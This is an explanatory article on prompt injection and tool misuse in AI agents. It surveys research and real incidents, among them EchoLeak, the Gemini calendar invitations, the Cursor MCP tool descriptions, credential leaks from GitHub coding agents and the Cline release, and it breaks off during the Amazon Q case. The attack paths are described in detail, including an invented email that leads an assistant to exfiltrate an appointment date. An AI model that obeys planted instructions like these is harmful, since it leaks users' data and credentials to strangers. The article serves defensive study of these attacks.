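# Prompt injection and tool misuse in deployed AI agents, and sandboxing as a defence

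## How text that an agent reads can become an action

An AI agent is software built around a language model, which chooses tools for a task and picks each next step based on what they return. The tools are ordinary software that can, for example, search a mailbox, run commands on a computer or issue refunds. Agents are useful largely because they read on their users' behalf, but much of what they read was written by strangers, in emails, web pages, shared files and other people's code. A stranger who controls some of that text can put instructions in it, and the agent may carry them out. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or injection for short. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them consider it the top security threat to AI agents.

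Prompt injection can lead to tool misuse, which means any harmful or unauthorised use of a tool by an agent. An agent can also misuse a tool without an attacker, for instance by deleting the wrong folder. To defend against injection, developers train models to ignore planted instructions. They also impose restrictions that hold whatever the model outputs. One example is a sandbox, an environment outside the model's control that limits which files, network addresses and credentials a tool can reach.

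### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer wraps it in an application that carries out requests. The model never runs anything itself, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models. The loop runs as follows:

1. The user makes a request. The application sends it to the model, along with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, what it does and which arguments it takes.
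2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For an email tool, the arguments would be an address and a message.
3. The application reads the tool call and runs the matching code.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model returns a final answer or stops for some other reason.

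OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same cycle for the GPT models. The list of tools is itself text, and it goes into the system message, the part of the input that holds the developer's standing instructions. A tool description from an outside party therefore sits among the most trusted text the model receives. Tool results are usually text too, in whatever format the programmer chooses. OpenAI also offers a strict mode, but it guarantees only that a tool call has the right fields in the right form, so an email call with a valid address and message passes no matter who suggested the address.

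The developer's application does not always receive each step as it happens. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web page retrieval, on its own servers, where the model can search, read the results and search again several times before the application receives anything.

### Context, proposed action and gate

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a benchmark that exposes an agent to planted instructions through live but test-controlled accounts, give this loop a compact notation. At step $t$ the agent's context has four parts:

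$$C_t = (C_{\text{sys-dev}},\; C_{\text{user}},\; C_{\text{agent},t},\; C_{\text{env},t})$$

The first part holds the developer's rules, and $C_{\text{user}}$ holds the user's request. Both are trusted. $C_{\text{agent},t}$ is the record of the agent's own messages and proposed actions so far. $C_{\text{env},t}$ holds everything from outside, including tool results, web pages, emails, and messages from other people in a group chat.

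A function $\Gamma$ turns the context into the model's actual input, $x_t = \Gamma(C_t)$, which is a sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The model, written $\Pi$, maps that input to an action, $u_t = \Pi(x_t)$. The action is either a reply in ordinary language or a tool call $u_t = (i, a)$, where $i$ picks the tool and $a$ gives its arguments. Before a tool call runs, it meets a gate $\mathcal{P}$:

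$$d_t = \mathcal{P}(C_t, u_t) \in \{\text{ALLOW}, \text{REVIEW}, \text{BLOCK}\}$$

ALLOW means the tool runs and its result is added to the context. REVIEW pauses execution until a person approves or refuses the call, and BLOCK denies it. In this scheme, an agent with no added defence still has a gate, but the gate allows any call that the deployment's ordinary restrictions don't stop.

The problem starts when the stranger's email and the user's request, which are separate in $C_t$, are joined into one sequence in $x_t$. The model works from $x_t$, but the gate takes $C_t$ as its input, so it can still take into account where each piece of text came from. If the gate consists of fixed rules, its output also does not depend on how persuasive the email is.

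Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the planted content affected what the agent did and the attacker achieved their concrete goal. This excludes cases where the agent fails at its task for unrelated reasons, or starts to follow the planted instruction but never completes it.

### One sequence of tokens

Developers try to keep text from different sources distinct within the sequence. They place markers around each stretch of text to label it as system instructions, user message, tool output and so on, and they train models to give those labels different weight. System instructions should take priority over user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions. The model learns this ranking in training, but nothing enforces it.

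Sometimes the label is wrong. Zhao and colleagues inspected OpenClaw, the agent software in their benchmark, and found that messages from any member of a group chat entered the context with the user's label, while tool results had a separate label. Every group-chat attack in their test succeeded.

Correct labels may not help as much as one would hope either. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined which role models internally assign to a piece of text. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Each passage appeared under all five roles, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to 200 real conversations, with the user's messages relabelled as tool output. If the markers determined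 the model's internal representation, the classifier should have identified those messages as tool output. But the messages still sounded like a user, and across four models the classifier gave them a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

This internal measure also correlated with whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. Ye and colleagues conclude that models which resist injection mostly do so by recognising familiar attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to unfamiliar ones. They studied models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is an open question whether the largest commercial models separate roles more cleanly.

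### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, received a text to translate but followed an instruction inside it instead. The next day the programmer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, one of the best-understood flaws in web security. A Twitter user had written of a "prompt-injection attack" that May, but Willison popularised the term.

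Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting a visitor's text into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of, say, a name can then make the database delete or reveal its contents. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately as a value, so the database never interprets that text as a command.

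Willison hoped that language models might get something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the two, and that injection through the data field still worked. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the original post saying that the parameterised approach looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

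On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns that security staff who assume the two are alike will choose the wrong defences. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. Because the engine treats instructions and data differently, a fix can enforce the distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and it puts a sentence from the developer and a sentence from a stranger through the same calculation. Filters that look for attacks, training that favours the developer's instructions and markers around the data are all attempts to add the distinction to a technology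 that lacks it.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that developers should aim to make it rarer and less damaging. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong component for it. This argument is based on how present models work, so it does not rule out a better future design. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, told a London trade conference that models still had no reliable way to enforce privilege boundaries within the token sequence (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

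Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave a further obstacle, because an agent often needs to take direction from what it reads, whereas a database never needs to treat a customer's surname as a command. Chang and colleagues describe a document containing an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. That instruction is legitimate if the user asked the agent to do what the document requires, but if the user asked for a summary, the agent should only summarise it. The sender can matter as much as the task. A request for details of a planned share offering may be routine from a colleague and an attack from anyone else. A rule that agents must never follow instructions in retrieved text would prevent injection, but it would also stop much of the work people want agents to do.

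### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Goodside's translation example is a direct injection, in which the person using the application types text that overrides the developer's instructions. This usually harms the developer. In an indirect injection, a third party places instructions in content that the agent later retrieves. The user has done nothing unusual, but their data, money or accounts are often at stake.

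Jailbreaking, unlike prompt injection, attacks the safety training that makes a model refuse certain requests. According to Willison (2024), an attack is prompt injection only if the application combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from someone else; otherwise it is jailbreaking. In practice, people use the terms more loosely, and Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as injections. The distinction still matters because developers who think prompt injection means coaxing a chatbot into saying something embarrassing tend to treat it as the model vendor's problem, when the weakness is in the application they have built.

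Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They note that earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user. They demonstrated the indirect form against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and test applications they built on GPT-4. An attacker could put instructions on a public web page for a search to retrieve, or send them by email. Text hidden from human visitors to a page still reached Bing Chat's model and affected it.

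Greshake and colleagues argue that once an application feeds retrieved text to a model, processing untrusted text amounts to executing untrusted code, with the model as the computer. When someone opens a malicious program, it can do whatever that person's account can do. Injection is easier for the attacker in one respect, because a program has to spell out each step, whereas a planted instruction may need only to state a goal and let the model work out the steps. Their demonstrations were qualitative and gave no success rates, and some of the threats they described concerned products that barely existed at the time. These included an attack on personal assistants that read email, look up private data and send email in response, and an injection that spreads from mailbox to mailbox as each assistant passes it on.

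### The confused deputy

The underlying pattern is older than language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics. The operating system therefore let it write files in its own directory, where the company also kept its billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

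The compiler's code was correct. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler acting with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to indicate which authority it was using for which file. He preferred to fix this with capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

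An agent is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the user's authority to send mail or spend money, but it takes some of its direction from text written by people who lack that authority. David C recommends thinking of prompt injection in these terms, but notes that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct control of the agent's tools. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to operate the user's payment system, because the user would not let the stranger operate it.

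### Three conditions for data theft

One harm an attacker can cause is exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together make it easy. The agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker has no way to give the agent instructions, and without an outward channel the agent cannot send out what it gathers.

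Users can assemble the combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents load tools published by other parties, and Willison complains that it encourages people to mix tools freely. A calendar connector and a web reader may each be harmless alone but risky together. Some single tools meet all three conditions. Email is close to the standard case, since an email tool can read private data, receive text from anyone and send messages.

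The outward channel is the hardest of the three to recognise because it need not look like sending a message. Any tool that can request a web address can send data out, because the address itself can carry the data. Loading an image or showing the user a link to click can work the same way. Willison had collected dozens of reported attacks of this kind on commercial products, and in almost all of them the vendor responded promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left.

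An agent that meets only two of the conditions can still be unsafe. Poireault reported that Fogel called the framework a helpful heuristic but cautioned that researchers had already shown attacks that work with two. Two can be enough when the attacker wants something other than data. The attacker's goals in LivePI include switching off a computer's firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. Neither requires private data to leak, only a planted instruction and a tool that can carry it out.

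### A message addressed to the assistant

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages. The assistant has three tools, for reading messages, searching the mailbox and sending mail. It proposes a call to read the unread messages, the gate allows it, and five messages enter the context. Four are ordinary. The fifth is from a stranger and is addressed to the assistant rather than the user. It asks the assistant to find the date of the user's next dental appointment and send it in a reply.

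Many models would mention in the summary that a stranger had asked for the appointment date, as a good summary should. If the model follows the message instead, its next tool call searches the mailbox for the dentist's confirmation, which looks much like the reading the user asked for. The call after that emails the appointment date to the stranger's address, and all its fields are valid. A permissive gate would let the email go out, and the user would receive a summary that might give no sign of it. A gate that returns REVIEW would show the user an unrequested reply to an unknown address. A rule against sending anything during a summarising task would return BLOCK.

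Of the three conditions, the outward channel is the one to remove here, because the assistant can summarise mail without sending any. It still needs access to the private data, since its task is to read the mailbox. Limiting it to known senders would leave out much of what the user wants summarised, and would not help if the attacker were a colleague or had taken over a colleague's account. If the assistant has no send tool, and its display neither loads outside images nor shows links from the messages, the model can still follow the stranger's instruction to look up the appointment, but the date can appear only in a summary that only the user reads. The stranger could still distort that summary, for example by getting the assistant to leave out one of the other four messages.

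## Attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products

The last example, with the stranger's email, was invented, but researchers have made shipped products behave in much the same way. Security writers call an attack "demonstrated" when researchers have shown that it worked on a real product but no victims are known. The best-documented cases differ in what the agent read, how the attacker exploited it, and how much the vendor changed afterwards.

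### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's emails, files and chats by searching them for relevant material and adding what it finds to the model's context. An outsider can therefore get text into that context by emailing an employee. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that such an email could make Copilot leak private data, an attack they named EchoLeak. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes a single crafted email from a sender with no account on the victim's systems. The email got past a classifier Microsoft had built to catch injections and a filter on links in Copilot's answers.

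The EchoLeak attack could take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without using a tool for sending it. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) classed EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack he had already seen in a dozen products, in which a link carries private data out when the user clicks it. Aim Labs' version needed no click, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, it could take any data in Copilot's context regardless of what the user did.

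Copilot was acting with the employee's authority, which makes this another case of the confused deputy. Its permission model is strict, but it governs which files Copilot may open for a given employee, and the employee was entitled to open these. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the Aim Labs researchers' complaint that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data at all.

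Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, about four months after the report, and the details came out on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

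### Calendar invitations to Gemini

A stranger who knows someone's email address can usually send them a calendar invitation, so attackers can plant instructions in invitations as well as emails. In August 2025 Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair published *Invitation Is All You Need*, which describes a set of attacks on Google's assistant Gemini. When the victim asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation, and the planted text led it to misuse other tools connected to the victim's account. In one attack, Gemini operated the lights and shutters of a flat, which blocking its channels for sending data out would not have prevented. Google said it had added defences, including more requests for user confirmation, and that no attacker had used the technique.

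Google's changes did not stop attacks through calendar invitations. In January 2026, researchers at Miggo Security again used invitations with hidden instructions against Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

### A hostile tool description in Cursor

Tool descriptions reach the model as more trusted text than emails or invitations. Invariant Labs, which builds security software for agents, showed that an attacker can exploit them. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments on Cursor, a popular program in which an agent writes and edits code. Cursor can load tools from MCP servers, which other parties may run.

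In the first experiment, the researchers built a server with a single tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the agent to read certain files on the user's computer. When the user asked for a sum, the agent used the user's own file access to read a file of credentials for other MCP servers and a private key for logging in to other machines. It then sent both to the server as an extra argument in the call to the adding tool. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval box showed a simplified summary that hid the full arguments, so even a careful user would have approved it as an ordinary addition.

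The second experiment connected two servers, a trusted one with an email tool and the hostile one with its adding tool. This time the agent did not have to call the hostile tool, because reading the tool's description was enough to change how the agent used the email tool. Every email went to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The switch was visible in the conversation record only in the arguments of the email tool call. A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that an untrusted server could take a user's message history from an agent that was also connected to a trusted WhatsApp server. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this, because the agent could already read the messages.

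Users may install such a tool because it need not look hostile at the time, as one of the researchers, Beurer-Kellner (2025), pointed out in a separate post. A publisher can offer something useful, wait until people rely on it, and then change the description, which many users never see. Malicious updates like this have long been a problem in collections of shared software. The attack still takes more work than EchoLeak, because the victim has to choose the attacker's server, whereas anyone can send an email.

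Invariant Labs named no victim and described no fix by Cursor's developer. It recommended that programs show users the full descriptions, detect any change to a description after approval, and put stricter boundaries between servers. It sells products for the last of these, so it had a commercial interest in the problem.

### Coding agents that read pull requests and comments

Software projects give strangers an unusually direct route to an agent. On GitHub, where many developers keep their code, anyone with an account can usually report a problem in a public project by opening an issue, or propose a change by opening a pull request. The project can set either one to start a workflow, an automated series of steps that GitHub runs, and some workflows now include an agent that sorts issues or reviews changes. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that these agents commonly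 hold a GitHub token, a credential for acting on the project, and that many start in response to events that any account can trigger.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed that planted text could make three such agents reveal the credentials stored in their workflows. Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The table draws on The Next Web's account and on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

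| Agent | What it read | Where the credentials appeared | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | In a comment on the pull request or in the workflow's log | Blocked one of the agent's commands, updated the documentation, paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | The title of an issue and comments on it | In a comment on the issue | Added warnings to the system prompt, paid $1,337 |
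| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Text in an issue that the web page does not display | On GitHub | Classed it as a known limitation of the architecture, paid $500 |

In all three cases the agent ran commands with the project's credentials, and the stranger who wrote the text had no such access. The attacker did not need a server to receive the data, since it left through GitHub itself. The first two attacks started without any action by the victim. For Copilot, a developer had to assign the issue to the agent, and would have seen nothing odd in the issue.

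Guan was unimpressed by the fixes. Google's extra warnings only give the model more text to process, and its agent kept the same tools. Anthropic removed one command, but it could have applied least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task needs, by limiting the reviewing agent to the tools required for reviewing. Judging by the design, Guan believes an altered form of the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work, but did not attempt a full bypass after the change.

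Anthropic received the report in October 2025, raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 after confirming that the attack could also take GitHub tokens, and paid the bounty in November. The Next Web reported that none of the three vendors published a security advisory or requested a CVE entry. The programs companies use to check their software against CVE entries would therefore not flag an old version of one of these agents. Anthropic did warn users in *Claude Code Security Review*, the guide that comes with the tool, that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and should review only trusted pull requests. It also recommends a setting that makes outside contributors wait for approval before a workflow runs.

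Three agents are too few to show how common the weakness was. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues, including Guan (2026), built a system that searches for workflows an outsider could hijack and tests each one. They collected 112,568 workflows from active GitHub projects and reported that 4,174 (3.7%) could be hijacked. They also tested 9,154 templates for n8n, a service for automating business tasks, and found eight that could be hijacked.

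Fendley and colleagues counted a workflow only if the whole attack worked, from the outsider's text to a consequence such as a leaked credential. To avoid attacking the real projects, they copied each one into a private project of their own, with made-up secrets and limited permissions. A copy does not carry over every setting of the original, though. Some of the real projects may have made outsiders wait for approval, for example, so the 4,174 could include a few that an outsider could not have attacked in practice. The findings trace back to 15 widely used components, including the official ones for Claude Code and Gemini CLI, so fixing one could protect many projects. By the time they wrote the paper, the researchers had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations.

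### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

An attacker can also use an agent against its user without giving the model any instructions. Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model work inside the user's browser, has nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The user starts a task with a click on Anthropic's website. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security reported that another extension could also start these tasks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the other extension could forge the click, because Claude for Chrome did not check that it came from a person.

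The model behaved correctly. It received a task that Anthropic had written, through the channel Anthropic had built for it, and carried it out with the user's logged-in accounts. Training the model to resist planted instructions would not have prevented the attack, because this was tool misuse without indirect prompt injection. The fix is conventional, since the extension has to verify who is sending a request. Anthropic had already limited outside requests to the fixed tasks in May, in response to an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Manifold complained that this restricted what another extension could request but not who could make requests.

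Manifold reported its findings on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day, according to TechRadar. Anthropic later closed the reports as resolved, but Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker needs an extension on the victim's browser that can already run code on Anthropic's site, and in the default mode the user still has to approve the forged task. Manifold therefore rated the flaw high severity in the default mode and critical for users who had switched approval off.

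Counting this case among "hijacked agents" would mix two problems with different remedies. An ordinary software check can distinguish a real click from a forged one, but no check can distinguish a user's instruction from someone else's as reliably.

### Nine ways in which injections differ

Even among true injections, the label covers attacks that call for different defences. Chang and colleagues sort them along nine dimensions, each with two categories. They judge the planted text together with the user's task and the system it enters, and by what the attacker intends, whether or not the agent complies. To try the scheme out, they classified six public attacks on real products:

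| Dimension | Question | The six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Does the system's policy treat the source as trusted? | 5 no, 1 yes |
| Fragmentation | Does the attack need more than one planted text? | 5 no, 1 yes |
| Presentation visibility | Can the user see the text in the normal view? | 5 yes, 1 no |
| Instruction interpretability | Once visible, can a person understand it without decoding or translating? | 5 yes, 1 no |
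| Conditionality | Does the instruction apply only if some stated condition holds? | 4 no, 2 yes |
| Agent state modification | Does it aim to change the agent's memory or settings for later tasks? | 5 no, 1 yes |
| Topic relation | Does it concern the subject of the user's task? | 4 no, 2 yes |
| Intended effect | Does it change which actions the agent takes, or only their content? | 4 actions, 2 content only |
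| Original-task completion | Does the attacker mean the user's task to succeed anyway? | 3 yes, 3 no |

Chang and colleagues picked the six for their variety, so the right-hand column does not show how common each kind is. The six include none of the attacks described above, but the same questions also distinguish those attacks from one another.

A defence that restricts only text from untrusted sources would have stopped EchoLeak and the GitHub attacks, which began with text from outsiders that a system can mark as untrusted. It would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, because that text arrived in a tool description, which MCP's security model assumes to be trustworthy. In one of the six, an attacker also used a trusted source, hiding instructions in a skill, a file of guidance that a user installs for an agent. The agent trusted those instructions as it did the rest of the skill.

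Whether human review can help depends partly on what the reviewer can see. A maintainer could have read the pull-request title that misled Anthropic's agent, but not the text that misled Copilot, because GitHub's page doesn't show it. In Cursor, the user couldn't see the planted description or the full arguments of the tool call.

The two Cursor experiments look alike but differ on the last two dimensions. In the first, the agent gave the user the sum but added actions, reading files that the addition did not require. A rule that fixes in advance which tools a task may use could have caught this. In the second, the user asked for an email and the agent called the email tool, which such a rule would allow, but it used the wrong recipient. The defence there has to compare the address in the call with the one the user gave. EchoLeak is closer to the second experiment, because the harm lay in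 the content of an answer that Copilot was supposed to write.

Memory can also delay an attack's effects. In another of the six, a document made Microsoft 365 Copilot store a malicious rule. The summary was fine, and Copilot stored the rule only after the user replied to a harmless question about whether the summary was useful. Deleting the document afterwards would not have removed the rule, and Copilot might later treat it as its own trusted guidance.

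### From a working path to a real attacker

One successful demonstration is enough to show that planted text could lead to harmful action in a product people were using. Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed the flaws that researchers reported in their products, which removes most of the doubt. But getting one email past Copilot doesn't show a researcher how many such emails other people have sent, if any.

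The lack of known victims is also stronger evidence that no attacks occurred in some cases than in others. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could search for signs of EchoLeak, although it had an interest in finding none. Nobody could search as thoroughly for attacks on the coding agents, which ran in thousands of separate projects. The owners of those projects had little reason to check their records when no vendor had published an advisory. The Next Web wrote of flaws "already being exploited in the wild" but gave no example involving Guan's three agents.

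A sceptic can fairly say that researchers choose favourable conditions. In the Cursor attack, the user had connected a hostile server, and in the forged-click attack, the victim had installed a hostile extension. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets* points out that GitHub's ordinary trigger for pull requests withholds a project's secrets when the request comes from an outside copy of the project. Researchers also put in a lot of effort. Fendley and colleagues tested their system and two general-purpose attack methods on three workflows. The general methods failed on the two workflows with restrictions enforced in code and succeeded on the one without strong restrictions. The researchers' own system, which first worked out what each agent could do, succeeded on all three.

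Attackers can choose their conditions too. Someone who wants anyone's credentials can ignore well-configured projects and look for a carelessly configured one. These are not hard to find, because public projects on GitHub display their workflow files. According to OODA Loop, most agent integrations that need secrets use a different trigger that does supply them. The count by Fendley and colleagues also suggests that favourable conditions were fairly common, even if some of the 4,174 would not have held up outside the laboratory.

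This reply is strongest for attackers who can choose among many victims. An attacker who wants one company's data has to work with that company's settings, and may need as much patience as the researchers had. Both kinds of attacker would also have to prefer injection to using a stolen password or sending an ordinary phishing email, and no demonstration can test whether they would.

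## Incidents in which someone was harmed

At least one attacker seems to have chosen prompt injection over a stolen password. On 17 February 2026, an unknown person used a credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding agent. The credential had very probably leaked through another agent that read strangers' messages. People and automated systems downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times. Incident registries classify this as realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence.

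### The unauthorised release of Cline

In December 2025, Cline's developers added a second agent, based on Claude, to their project on GitHub to read each new issue and write a first response. This agent, rather than Cline itself, was the one that went wrong. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and that it could run shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), reports that the issue's title went straight into the model's prompt. Khan tried the attack on a copy of the project, and the agent followed the instructions planted in the title every time.

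The agent's permissions let it read the project's code and write on issues, but not change the code. The only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. However, GitHub keeps a cache of files that a project's workflows can share, and another of Cline's workflows used that cache to build nightly test releases. That workflow held credentials for publishing Cline, which also worked for ordinary releases. Anyone who could run commands through the issue-reading agent could therefore tamper with cached files that the nightly workflow would load later, and so obtain its credentials.

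The harm was possible because an agent that strangers could prompt both had shell access and shared a cache with the release workflow. Cline said that giving the agent this shell access was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

The company had plenty of warning. The dates below come from Khan, Cline and an outside investigation by Bargury (2026), *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*.

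| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-reading agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and gets nothing back except a ticket number |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue in Cline's project with instructions planted in the title |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the findings; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
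| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan they hold credentials for Cline that still work; Khan forwards this to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses one of the old credentials to publish version 2.3.0; Cline withdraws it about eight hours later |

Cline's assurance of 11 February was mistaken because the company had deleted the wrong credential. The exposed one was for npm, the public registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. Cline then checked its work on a management page that showed no active credentials, although the exposed one still worked. The company later admitted to Khan that it should have investigated the warning instead of treating the job as done. The credential probably got out through the injection, but it was still usable eight days after Cline had removed the agent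 because of an ordinary clerical error.

Version 2.3.0 of Cline differed from the previous version only in that its installation also installed OpenClaw, the general-purpose agent software that Zhao and colleagues examined in their benchmark. StepSecurity, a firm that monitors npm, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. All of Cline's earlier releases had come from its automated pipeline with cryptographic proof of their origin, but this one came from a user account without it (Likhith, 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). npm did not require this proof, so the release stayed available for most of a working day.

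StepSecurity also reported the figure of 4,000 downloads, which isn't a count of machines or people, since automated systems download packages too. The Cline package normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to a security firm's report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. That is a little over 4,000 every eight hours, so the bad release probably reached about as many users as any other version would have in that time. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

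Opinions differ on how much harm this did. Cline rated the impact as low, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and no user data leaked. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs agreed, and said that the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous because that service runs permanently, has broad access and could give an attacker a lasting foothold. StepSecurity sells protection against such releases, and Likhith's argument depends on the service running. If Plate is right, most affected users had an unwanted program that sat idle until they removed it.

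But the harm was small because the attacker chose a harmless addition. The attacker could have used the same credential to publish a version that stole passwords, which is why Bargury objected to the low rating. The attacker could also have obtained credentials for the editor extension, which Khan's report covered along with the npm package and which had passed five million installs. Cline did replace the extension's credentials correctly on 9 February.

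The attacker is still unknown. Bargury found the issue of 28 January in a public archive of GitHub events, after someone had deleted the original. Its title closely resembled ones that Khan had tried in a test copy of the project, which Khan confirmed had been publicly visible. It looks as though somebody watched Khan prepare a private report and used the method before the vendor had read it. The same account had just probed a test project that another company had set up for bug hunters. Because of this, and because the added software was harmless, Bargury inferred that the person was probably a bug hunter proving a point. That may be so, but users still received software they had not asked for.

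The evidence doesn't fully connect the issue to the stolen credential. The attacker's scripts are gone, and Cline's account describes how someone could exploit the weakness but includes no record of the agent being exploited. Khan noticed that several nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed in a way that suggested a tampered cache, but could only call the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in. Injected text is very likely the immediate cause of the theft, but settling the question would require the agent's logs from 28 January.

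The Cline case is probably record AIR-2026-0036 in the catalogue that Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They record that someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised package version, and they code the event as one in which the agent acted and the harm was realised. These details fit Cline, but the entry doesn't name a product. They classify records by how an event came to light and file this one under "responsible disclosure", so anyone who looked only at their records of attacks in the wild would miss it.

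Cline responded with measures that do not rely on the model recognising an attack. It removed the agent and said that any future automation of this kind would be able to read content but not run commands. Workflows that hold publishing credentials no longer use the cache. Releases on npm now depend on a short-lived proof of identity from the pipeline, so there is no long-lived credential to steal. Staff must also test that revoked credentials have stopped working.

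### The wiping instruction in Amazon Q

Seven months earlier, a stranger had got an unauthorised change into another coding tool, the VS Code extension for Amazon Web Services' (AWS) coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. The extension had nearly one million installs. The added code was meant to call the Q agent on the user's own machine and tell it to delete files and cloud resources. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025) reports that the change entered the project on 13 July 2025 and that Amazon unknowingly released it on 17 July in version 1.84.0.

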